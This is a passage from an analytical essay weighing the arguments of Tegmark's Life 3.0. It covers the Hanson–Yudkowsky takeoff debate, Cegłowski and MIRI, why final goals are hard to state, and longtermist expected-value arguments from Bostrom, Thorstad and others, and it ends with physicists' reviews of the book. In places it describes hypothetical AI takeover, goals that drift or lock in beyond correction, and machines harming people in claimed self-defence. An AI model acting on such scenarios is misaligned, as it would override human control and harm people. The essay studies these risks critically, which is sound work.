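Hanson disputes this argument in his review. He says that *Life 3.0*, despite its title, has little about life redesigning its hardware and is really about AI rewriting its own software. In his reading, Tegmark assumes that somebody will discover a single, simple design that lets a computer become more intelligent in general and then learn any particular skill with modest data and hardware. Hanson sees nothing like this in people. Students mostly learn specific skills, and they struggle to apply even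 what they learned in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later.

He searched the book's 350 pages for reasons to believe in such a design and came away with a short list:

- Tegmark suspects that minds much better than ours are simple and easy to find.
- If one team found a way to grow much faster and kept it secret for long enough, nobody could catch up.
- People have coordinated over larger and larger distances through history.
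- A world with several AIs seems to Tegmark likely to turn into a world with one.
- Those who disagree should admit that they can't be very confident.

Hanson was "underwhelmed" and saw no reason to put much weight on Tegmark's suspicions, because technology has mostly improved gradually and leading teams have usually had only modest leads. The closest precedent he could think of was humans acquiring general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and even then they needed roughly a million years to take over.

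(Hanson is a little unfair to the story. He has Prometheus taking over the world in a few months, when it needs about two years even to begin on politics. He also says it manages without large datasets of people doing the tasks it learns, which is true as far as the story tells, but it does have a copy of much of the web.)

A commenter on Overcoming Bias explains his objection with an analogy. Imagine someone at the start of the industrial age defining an "ultraproductive factory" as one that can make any product. Such a factory could make a second one, the two could make four, and the first owner would soon dominate the world. The logic is sound, but real economies don't contain such factories, because specialised ones that trade with each other are far more efficient. Only the economy as a whole improves itself. The commenter says a single AI project could pull far ahead of the others if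 intelligence is a fairly simple process, but not if it is a mass of specialised parts and small optimisations.

The best reply to Hanson came two months after the book. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without seeing any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that it had discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge, and components from many specialised companies, to prevent any one team from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero needed one neural network and four of Google's own chips. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing every human in about two years, without any self-improvement.

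Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience. Hanson answered that computing had always had simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as programs that sort lists, and that another one was little evidence about how to run a whole economy. He was right that Go is narrow, but the result weakens his general point about accumulated skill, since that skill turned out to be useless in this case. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score predictions the two men had made in passing, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better.

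Cegłowski broke the argument into six premises: thinking minds exist, the brain is ordinary matter, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers can become much faster, an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and it would want to improve itself repeatedly. He had little quarrel with the first four, and most of the technical objections in Idle Words are to the last two. He argued that a young AI would have to learn from people and the world, which respond at human speed, and noted that clever animals have long childhoods. He also argued that a surgeon can't keep getting better at surgery by operating on the part of her brain that is good at it. The neural networks of 2016 seemed to him just as tangled, with no obvious part to adjust, and he thought their progress came mostly from more data. He also questioned whether intelligence brings a desire to improve, since the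 smartest person he ever met spent his time playing World of Warcraft.

MIRI replied that a program, unlike a surgeon, can install a faster version of itself and restart. It also argued that an AI could shorten its childhood by learning from existing records. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in 3.6 hours, so an AI trained on a year of its records would gain some 50,000 years of experience. This is a good answer for skills that people have already recorded, but somebody still has to carry out new experiments. MIRI also thought that companies would have little reason to build an unambitious AI that lies around playing games.

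Cegłowski also advised his audience to consider who was making the argument. He said that if people in robes come to your door with an excellent case that a UFO will land in two years, the robes are still a reason to doubt them. MIRI agreed that such signs count for something until you have heard the arguments, but noted that many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost.

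### Whether one team would stay ahead

If takeoff were fast, Tegmark would have a strong case for a single winner. With two teams six months apart, the leader would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubled every year, but 67 million times as capable if it doubled every week. The leader would also have to stop others from copying it, which is why the Omega team spends so much on shell companies and disinformation.

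Hanson objects that this doesn't show whether anyone will find such a fast way to grow, and history gives him some support. In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he compared three earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying them. Edinburgh benefited from industrialising early but did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could copy its methods. If the pattern holds, pioneers in AI will have an even smaller advantage, since information leaks more easily than it used to.

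His other test case is the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 they showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. If improving its own tools could put a small team far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have managed it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools made his programmers more productive but not more intelligent, whereas an AI would be improving the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

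Tegmark has another argument for a single winner, which doesn't depend on speed. If rival countries each controlled a superintelligence, whoever thought theirs was stronger might be tempted to strike first. Hanson expects a world of many AIs to be safer than this, because each would hold only a small share of the world's power and the rest could limit the damage it did. When a commenter on Overcoming Bias asked why, he replied that he was assuming that no small part of the world can destroy the whole, as has normally been true in the past. The commenter called this a huge assumption, because there are more ways to destroy something as complex as a human body than to protect it. Nuclear weapons have already made that assumption doubtful. A multipolar outcome would therefore rule out an Omega-style takeover but would not remove the danger.

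Hanson is less dismissive than his review makes him sound. In the 2011 debate he called a local explosion "a small chance that's worth looking into and protecting against". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which disputes his views, quotes him as predicting that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a roughly decade-long transition, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He and Tegmark disagree about whether one team could cause such a change by itself.

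### When one mistake could be final

Of Tegmark's arguments, the one about trial and error bears most directly on research. He says society spends more on safety for nuclear reactors than for mousetraps because a reactor accident is so much worse. Technology will eventually become so powerful that a single accident could outweigh all the benefits, and some people think accidental nuclear war is already an example. Past that point, people have to prevent the first accident instead of learning from it.

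Hanson is not convinced that technology in general needs more and more precaution. He thinks nuclear power is a particularly bad example of such a trend, since excessive regulation has arguably destroyed the industry. He adds that a general trend wouldn't be enough to support Tegmark's case, because Tegmark treats AI as a huge outlier that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong.

Tegmark's argument doesn't require the trend, but it does require AI to be that outlier, which depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If AI improved over decades, weaker systems would fail first, and people could survive those failures and learn from them. Even then, the lessons might not carry over to stronger systems. The Omega team's main fear is that Prometheus's goals will change as it improves, and watching an early version would not show them what goals a later one will have.

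Cegłowski's talk begins with a case in which scientists had to get it right the first time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Cegłowski thinks our understanding of minds is closer to seventeenth-century alchemy, and he doubts that people who can't build a secure webcam will write flawless values into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. MIRI took this as a good reason not to try writing flawless values. It proposed giving advanced AI limited tasks and making it accept correction, so that nobody has to solve ethics or be perfect at the first attempt.

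### Why a final goal is hard to state

Tegmark had already explained why he thinks flawless values are out of reach in a short paper, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014). The paper discusses the hope that a superintelligence with the right goals would protect humanity for good, which depends on the AI keeping those goals as it becomes more intelligent. It might keep them for the same reason that few people would accept a brain implant that made them cleverer but also made them want to kill their families.

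Tegmark doubts that this is enough, because an AI that understands the world better may find that its goal makes no sense. Suppose its makers tell it to get as many souls as possible into heaven. It might begin by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then learn enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, a case its instructions don't cover. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way.

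Tegmark also compares an AI's programmed goal to the "goal" of our genes, which is to make copies of themselves. People understand that goal and use contraceptives anyway. The example shows that the process that shapes a mind can leave it with goals other than the intended ones. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, a liking for sweet food and other feelings that used to lead to more descendants, and people who use contraceptives are still following those feelings. They never had the genes' goal, so the example doesn't show that intelligent beings abandon their goals, but ending up with the wrong goals is just as serious a problem for anyone building an AI.

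The more original part of the paper concerns physics. A chess program has a clear final goal because the game ends and the rules determine who won. A fully precise goal for the whole future of life would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, though there may be no such end. Words such as "good" and "happy" come from human evolution, so they may have no exact meaning in terms of particles. An AI that tried to maximise goodness would need a value for each of more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) possible arrangements, nearly all of which contain no people, planets or stars.

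Some quantities do have an exact physical definition, or probably could have one, but Tegmark finds none that he would want a superintelligence to maximise:

- Maximising entropy, a measure of disorder, would leave the universe uniform and dead.
- Maximising the share of matter in the form of one organism would work as well for bacteria as for humans.
- Maximising computation says nothing about what to compute.
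- Maximising consciousness could favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones.

Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any of these problems, so an AI with such a goal could do better by getting rid of us. Tegmark concludes that people must answer the great questions of ethics rigorously before they hand control to a superintelligence. He repeats this almost word for word in *Life 3.0*.

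An AI's goal may not need an exact definition. People use chairs even though nobody can define a chair in terms of particles. A goal doesn't have to list a value for every arrangement of matter, just as a chess program doesn't have to store every possible position. Tegmark's difficulty is most serious for an AI that pursues one goal forever and without limit, with nobody able to correct it. His paper is a good argument against building that kind of AI, but a weaker argument that philosophers must finish ethics before anyone can build a safe one.

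## From a vast future to a research priority: the moral argument

Even if Tegmark is right that life could one day fill millions of galaxies, and that an AI built this century could prevent this, a researcher choosing between AI and malaria still needs a moral reason to pick AI. The usual argument is that a life counts for as much in a million years as it does today, and that researchers should compare options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A small chance of saving an enormous future can then outweigh a near-certainty of saving a few people now.

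The philosopher Derek Parfit made the underlying intuition famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse. The surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps a billion years, but if they died too, none of those descendants would ever live.

### Counting lives that don't exist yet

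Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated this loss. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing roughly 10²⁹ lives. If software cannot be conscious, and ten billion biological humans could live around each star instead, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

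Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, though it may look like an argument for racing ahead with technology. Like Ord, he found that a delay loses very little compared with never starting. Raising the chance of ever settling the supercluster by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total happiness should simply "minimize existential risk".

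Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave a more cautious version that needs neither space travel nor simulated people. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, the future holds 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose somebody lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 10⁸. The expected gain is

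10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

a hundred million people, from a change in risk far too small for anyone to measure.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Ord considers AI the largest source of risk, with about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, and puts all natural causes together at one in ten thousand. These figures are his considered judgements rather than measurements. He also points out that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such catastrophes.

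Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version. It concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or what career someone chooses. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. By the far future they mean roughly everything more than a century away.

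Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good now is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. This saves a life for about $4,000, so a million dollars saves about 250 people. Their smallest scenario for the future, in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, contains 10¹⁴ lives. To match the bednets in that scenario, a million dollars has to lower the risk of extinction by only 2.5 in a trillion. Their largest scenario, with digital minds throughout the Milky Way, contains 10⁴⁵ lives. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario anyone takes at all seriously tends to determine the total number of expected lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives by itself, so how the other 99.99% is divided among smaller futures hardly matters.

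All these calculations multiply a change in this century's risk by the size of the whole future. That makes sense only if surviving this century means humanity will go on to have that future.

### What happens if the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He asks what follows if someone believes, as many longtermists do, that existential risk is very high. He doesn't question expected value or the worth of future people.

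Call the value of a century of human life v, and suppose that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4v. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a research programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. Surviving the century is worth 5v, the century itself plus the 4v that follows, so the future is now worth 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v instead of 4v. The programme has gained a tenth of a century. In general, the chance of survival rises by f·r and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is

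f·r × v/r = f·v.

A more dangerous world has more risk for the programme to remove but less future to save. These two effects exactly offset each other, so the risk r cancels out. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger. One is to assume that later centuries will be better or more populous than ours. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the same 10% cut is worth 0.5v, and if it grows with the square, 4.5v. Growth with the cube, which best suits Tegmark's picture of steady expansion through space, gives 60.5v. But expansion would have to start soon, because at a risk of 20% a century few civilisations last long enough to benefit. Another is to assume that today's work also reduces the risk in every later century. A 10% cut in all of them is then worth five-ninths of v, and a 90% cut 45v.

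Suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century and then falls permanently to 0.01% a century. If humanity survives this century, the future, including this century, is worth about 10,000v. The research programme raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, which increases the expected value of the future from about 8,000v to 8,200v. This gain of 200v is two thousand times the earlier gain.

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. Under this hypothesis, greater danger again makes protection more valuable, as we would ordinarily expect. The same proportional cut in risk gains 200v if the risk in a single perilous century is 20%, but only 20v if it is 2%.

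The dangerous period has to be short. With two perilous centuries the gain is 160v, with ten it is 27v and with twenty only 3v. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end on Monday, she should do all she can to survive the weekend. If it will last all year, she might as well enjoy the time she has. The later risk also has to be extremely low, because if it falls only to 1%, the gain is about 2v even with a single perilous century. (His text links the 160v to a later risk of 0.1%, but his own table and formula give 16v there.)

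Bostrom's 2013 calculation shows how much is at stake in this disagreement. The table uses his figures of a billion people per century and a risk reduction of one in 10⁸, with a starting risk of 20% this century. The last column converts the result to dollars using Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life.

| What happens to the risk after this century | Expected lives gained | Cost of saving as many with bednets |
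| --- | --- | --- |
| It stays at 20% a century | 50 | $200,000 |
| It falls to 0.01% a century | 100,000 | $400 million |
| It disappears for a billion years | 100 million | $400 billion |

The same tiny cut in risk is worth two million times as much in the last row as in the first, and the rows differ only in what happens after everyone alive today has died.

### Reasons to expect safety later

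Tegmark is asserting a time of perils when he says that decisions in the next few decades could settle what happens over billions of years. Several people have tried to explain why such a period would end.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the hypothesis, thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom and that wisdom might catch up. Ord describes humanity as an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that such changes are far too weak, because the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a single world government would have at most twenty times as many people to care about as their governments do now.

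Others expect wealth to make us safer. As people get richer, another television adds less to their lives and staying alive is worth more to them, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model of this idea, existential risk is proportional to Cᵋ/Hᵝ, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety goods, and ε and β are constants. If C doesn't raise the risk much faster than H lowers it, and the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the best policy eventually drives risk towards zero. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

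Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has doubts. The people most worried about extinction blame new technology more than consumption, and technology helps to produce dangerous goods as well as safety goods. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. He also argues that governments won't automatically adopt the best policy, because each country would rather leave the expense to others and politicians face elections every few years.

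*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) extends the model to a world where AI has taken control. If people can still correct the AI's goals, it should take extinction risk into account and invest in safety as Aschenbrenner's planner would. But if its goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, it may keep spending too little on safety. A human society might have noticed this mistake after fifty years, but under such an AI it could become permanent.

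Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but such natural disasters make up very little of Ord's estimate. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence able to take over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but Thorstad notes that they would take millennia to establish, far too late to make the time of perils short.

That leaves AI itself, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. For Tegmark's claim, AI is the most important route to safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and warn people about the consequences of big decisions. Several of Tegmark's twelve outcomes include a guardian of this kind. But to keep the risk at 0.01% a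 century, the guardian's goals would have to survive a million years of upgrades, with a good chance that nothing went fatally wrong in the first few thousand. Tegmark doubts that anyone knows how to make goals last like that.

AI could also make the coming decades decisive without causing extinction. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, distinguishes the time of perils from "value lock-in", in which a new technology lets whoever is in charge preserve their values indefinitely. A lasting tyranny could be very safe from extinction, which would prolong the harm to its victims. Thorstad's model leaves out this possibility because it treats every existential catastrophe as human extinction. But the argument from lock-in depends on a similar assumption about permanence, since a dictatorship with a 20% chance of collapsing each century would last only about five centuries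 on average.

Thorstad's critics have a simpler reply, which is that their case doesn't require certainty about any of this. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of ever getting risk close to zero. In the example above, a 1% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, with a 99% chance that it never falls, makes the programme worth about 2v, twenty times the original 0.1v. Even a one in two thousand chance of that fall would double the original value. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

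It is hard to justify odds of two thousand to one against a short time of perils, so this reply largely succeeds against the claim that cutting risk is worth only f·v. But it doesn't restore the figure of a hundred million lives. A 1% chance of the table's middle row gives about a thousand lives, and a 1% chance of the bottom row, in which nothing threatens humanity for a billion years, gives a million. A danger that rises for decades, drops by a factor of thousands and never returns would be historically strange, and anyone who gives it a substantial probability needs to argue for it.

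### Very small chances of very large gains

Bostrom's method can be extended without limit to larger and less likely futures. Someone who gives some probability to a billion safe years can give a smaller one to a trillion, and if the number of lives grows faster than the probability shrinks, the least likely futures will dominate every decision. Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to create a vast number of happy lives in return. You don't believe him, but if the number he names is big enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value.

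Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities, while most of their other assumptions can change without much effect. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests asking for two things before trusting an estimate of expected lives, namely confident bounds on its inputs and a search for other hypotheses that score at least as high. The search is the useful requirement here, because the mugger's promise is no more credible than the opposite promise from another stranger, and a researcher who has considered only one speculative catastrophe can't know that it deserves to come first.

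The critic Steven Poole made the modest version of the argument in a Daily Telegraph review of *Life 3.0*, which TimesLIVE also ran as *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017). He noted that sceptics might prefer to worry about global warming, but thought Tegmark made a good case. In Poole's view, even a very small chance of extinction soon is "worth thinking about", and superintelligence arguably belongs in the same category as an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

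The asteroid comparison works for Poole's purpose, since it is sensible to watch for asteroids that will almost certainly not hit us. But scientists can use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit, and they know what a telescope survey adds, while nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a thousand times his estimate for all natural risks combined, and most of the disagreement is about whether such an estimate means anything. The asteroid risk is also about the same in every century, so it gives no reason to think that this century is special.

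Tegmark's own comparison to home insurance has a different weakness. His 1%, which is not tiny, is the chance of the disaster or of the technology that could cause it, but the calculation needs the chance that a particular piece of work prevents the disaster. An insurer pays when the house burns down, whereas a safety researcher may work for thirty years on a method that nobody uses. One researcher's chance of preventing the disaster may be minute even if the danger is great. The chance could be much larger for a government deciding whether to fund a whole field, so Pascal's mugging is a more serious objection to some career advice than to a public research budget.

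### Spending now or later

Someone who accepts all of this might still invest the money for later instead of spending it now. MacAskill points out that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. Even if humanity had a 20% chance of dying out in each century, the fund's expected value would be 11,000 times the original sum. Future altruists would also know more about science and ethics, so they might spend it better. Spending now is justified only if the present offers opportunities that later generations won't have.

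MacAskill measures how "influential" a time is by how much expected good people can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. He thinks it quite unlikely that we live at the most influential time ever. He first argues that this is extremely improbable before looking at any evidence, because if huge numbers of people will live after us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be among the most influential. This is awkward for longtermists, because the larger they expect the future to be, the less likely it is that our generation is the decisive one. He also argues that people's ability to influence events has grown throughout history, so we should expect later generations to have more influence than we do.

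The philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, his reply to MacAskill. He objects that the first depends on defining the hypothesis in a way its supporters traditionally haven't. MacAskill's claim also doesn't settle whether to fund AI safety research now. That research could deserve money today even if the year 2400 turned out to be more influential, as long as some of the work has a deadline. If Tegmark is right that superintelligence may come within decades and that the research may take 30 years, a fund that opens in 2226 will be too late to pay for it. If he is wrong about the timing, the research is much less urgent and saving the money looks better.

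### Counting only people who already exist

Some people think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody. On such "person-affecting" views, extinction is bad for the people who die, but it doesn't matter that the galaxies stay empty. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that the six billion people then alive would lose an average of 40 years of life, which made extinction a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. On these views, preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

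Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10⁸ would still save 60 of those six billion people in expectation, slightly more than the 50 lives in the table's first row. At the bednet price, that is worth $240,000, and a cut of one percentage point is worth a million times as much, $240 billion. (The comparison is rough, because bednets mostly save small children, who have more than 40 years ahead of them.) Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough for their benefits to people alive today to justify them. So a case for AI safety research can survive without longtermism, provided the research can cut the risk by something like a percentage point, which nobody has shown.

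Caring only about existing people can also be a reason to hurry. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who will die without it. When he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress slow.

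The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead* that this single-minded focus on people alive today is very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism. Bostrom says openly that he has left future generations for another paper. But his simple model has a problem even if only existing people matter. It considers only the average number of life-years, so it would also justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Few of those who care only about existing people would accept that. They might also want their children to grow up, or the world to continue after them, and the model leaves out those wishes.

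### What governments could do with the argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepted Tegmark's moral argument but doubted that it would change anything. In a Guardian review that also ran as Gulf News' *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, he wrote that Tegmark is probably right to take the subject to a cosmic level, but that most readers won't follow him. He argued that political systems "barely manage to make decisions on the scale of decades", so they can hardly plan for millennia. He expected shareholders worried about quarterly revenues, and politicians stirring up fear of terrorists, to make the decisions instead.

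Acting on Tegmark's claim would require less of politicians than this suggests. If the danger is concentrated in the next few decades, a government can do its part by getting through those decades, which would benefit its own voters. It doesn't need to plan for the far future. Harari's pessimism is a stronger objection to the time of perils hypothesis. If governments are as short-sighted as he says, it is hard to see how later risks would fall to 0.01% a century and stay there, unless something other than governments reduced them and kept them low.

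*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an economic reason to expect short-sightedness. In its model, parents care about their descendants, but having children can't protect a family line from human extinction. A higher risk of extinction makes the future less likely to happen, so people discount it more and invest less in it, including in preventing extinction. The paper recommends binding treaties and international coordination on AI safety to counteract this. Thorstad's argument has the same odd result that greater danger weakens the reason to act, though his argument is about what we ought to do rather than what people will do.

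How much research should change is a separate question from whether the far future matters most. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism. They may show that the next million dollars does the most good when spent on the far future, but that could be because a few cheap projects have been neglected. Once those are funded, the next best far-future project may do less good than bednets. Bostrom's calculation therefore doesn't show that a large part of the world's scientists should move to AI safety.

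*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments that AI might take over are weak, the case for putting existential risk first weakens too, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive priorities. Whether the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁴⁵, a funder would still need to know how likely AI is to take over and whether research now can make it safer.

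## How cosmologists and other physicists judged the claim

Other cosmologists were well placed to check Tegmark's physics, but they published very little about *Life 3.0*. Two of the most famous endorsed it on the jacket, and one reviewed it for a physics magazine. Physicists wrote much more about AI before the book came out, because in 2015 a website asked a large group of scientists and writers about thinking machines, and many physicists answered.

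### Rees and Hawking on the jacket

Publishers ask for endorsements and print the ones they like, so an endorser's praise is less informative than the specific claims he commits himself to. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, thinks AI may soon transform the world, but in the endorsement that Penguin Random House prints, he writes that "the jury is out" on whether the result will be utopian or catastrophic. He recommends the book as a help in assessing the odds but gives no odds of his own.

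Stephen Hawking goes further, calling this "the most important conversation of our time" and wanting everyone to ask what they can do now. Most of his endorsement comes from the 2014 article he signed with Tegmark, so it should not count as a second, independent opinion. Neither endorser mentions billions of years or other galaxies.

Hawking's predictions were bolder than his endorsement. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Hawking expected AI to improve and replicate itself, outperform humans and eventually replace them as a new form of life. This is roughly Tegmark's Life 3.0, though Tegmark doesn't think the outcome has to be so bad. Ingham, who had heard Hawking speak the year before his death in 2018, wrote afterward in *Stephen Hawking* that his position was more complex than the headlines suggested. Hawking thought powerful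 AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

Both endorsers also belonged to the same small circle as Tegmark. Rees had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Hawking and Tegmark were among its advisers.

### Keating's review

A commissioned review is better evidence, since a magazine can print one even if the reviewer hated the book. *Physics Today* commissioned one from Brian Keating, a cosmologist at the University of California, San Diego. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, Keating (2018) finds the main argument persuasive. He agrees that AI could be the weapon, or the enemy, that ruins civilisation unless people act with extreme care, and he takes the book's message to be that we must avoid both delay and mistakes. He also considers Tegmark more optimistic than Hawking or Elon Musk.

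His complaints are mostly about smaller things. He thinks Tegmark's definition of life is too narrow, because it isn't obvious that a bacterium qualifies, while a thermostat, which processes information, should. Both halves of this look wrong. A bacterium copies its DNA, which is Tegmark's own example, and no thermostat makes another thermostat. Keating is on firmer ground about the decimal places. If a person with an artificial knee is Life 2.1, he asks, is there any difference between Life 3.1 and Life 3.1415? He lists three more irritations:

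- The book has too much "hagiography" of Musk.
- It has too many plugs for funding the Future of Life Institute.
- It has too many photographs and lists of people talking about AI at dinners after workshops.

He calls these irritations minor and doesn't treat the fundraising as a reason to doubt the argument. His most serious question, which he raises in a single sentence, is what happens when two AIs fight over scarce resources. This is close to the dispute between Tegmark and Hanson about a world of many AIs.

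Keating, a cosmologist writing for physicists, never mentions the chapter on the cosmic endowment. He could have assessed its claims about black-hole power plants and reachable galaxies, but he discusses Musk and decimal places instead. His verdict therefore supports the claims that AI is dangerous and that preparation should start early, but it does not address whether the next few decades could determine what happens over the next few billion years.

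The magazine returned to the book once, in February 2020, in a review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The reviewer, Kanta Dihal, studies the stories people tell about AI and was not writing as a physicist. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) remarks in passing that *Life 3.0* is mostly about ways in which a superintelligence "might be horrible to us". This is a little unfair, since the book's twelve outcomes include two utopias and a protector god. Her main complaint is that too many people write about superintelligence.

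Keating also interviewed Tegmark in October 2026, when Tegmark called superintelligent AI a new species. That claim relied on the same idea of life that Keating had criticised eight years earlier. According to InternetUA, Tegmark said that robots surpassing people in both intelligence and physical ability could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He then imagined them covering California with data centres. If people tried to stop them from demolishing houses, the machines might see the residents as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence. People keep horses because the animals are useful or because they like them, he said, but they kill ants that get in the way. InternetUA gives no opinion from Keating.

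### Twelve physicists in 2015

Every year the literary agent John Brockman asked the contributors to his website, Edge, one question. The 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, drew 186 responses more than two years before *Life 3.0* came out. Twelve of them, all by physicists or astrophysicists, are some evidence of what the profession thought at the time. They are not a representative sample, because Brockman chose whom to ask, and his question quoted Hawking's warning and mentioned Rees's book *Our Final Hour*. The twelve also leave out other physicists who answered, including Tegmark.

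Nine of the twelve think such machines are possible, and none of the others calls them impossible. The nine usually give the same reason as Tegmark, which is that brains think and are made of ordinary matter. Carroll (2015), in *We Are All Machines That Think*, argues that physics now has a complete list of the particles and forces in the matter around us, which leaves no room for a life force. Carlo Rovelli, in Edge's *Just Other Natural Creatures Of A Natural World*, points out that a Ferrari is also just a suitably arranged pile of material.

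Mather and Rovelli disagree, however, about how close general AI is. Mather (2015), in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, expects it "fairly soon", because the potential profits run to trillions of dollars. To the objection that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it, he replies that 46 chromosomes build a brain without understanding it. Rovelli compares the gap between our best computers and a child's brain to the gap between a drop of water and the Pacific Ocean, so he considers any discussion of how to deal with thinking machines "totally premature".

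In the three sentences of *I Could Be Wrong*, Dyson (2015) doubts that thinking machines will exist in the foreseeable future. He adds that if he is wrong, his thoughts on the question are irrelevant, and if he is right, the question itself is irrelevant. His joke assumes that nobody has to prepare for something they consider unlikely.

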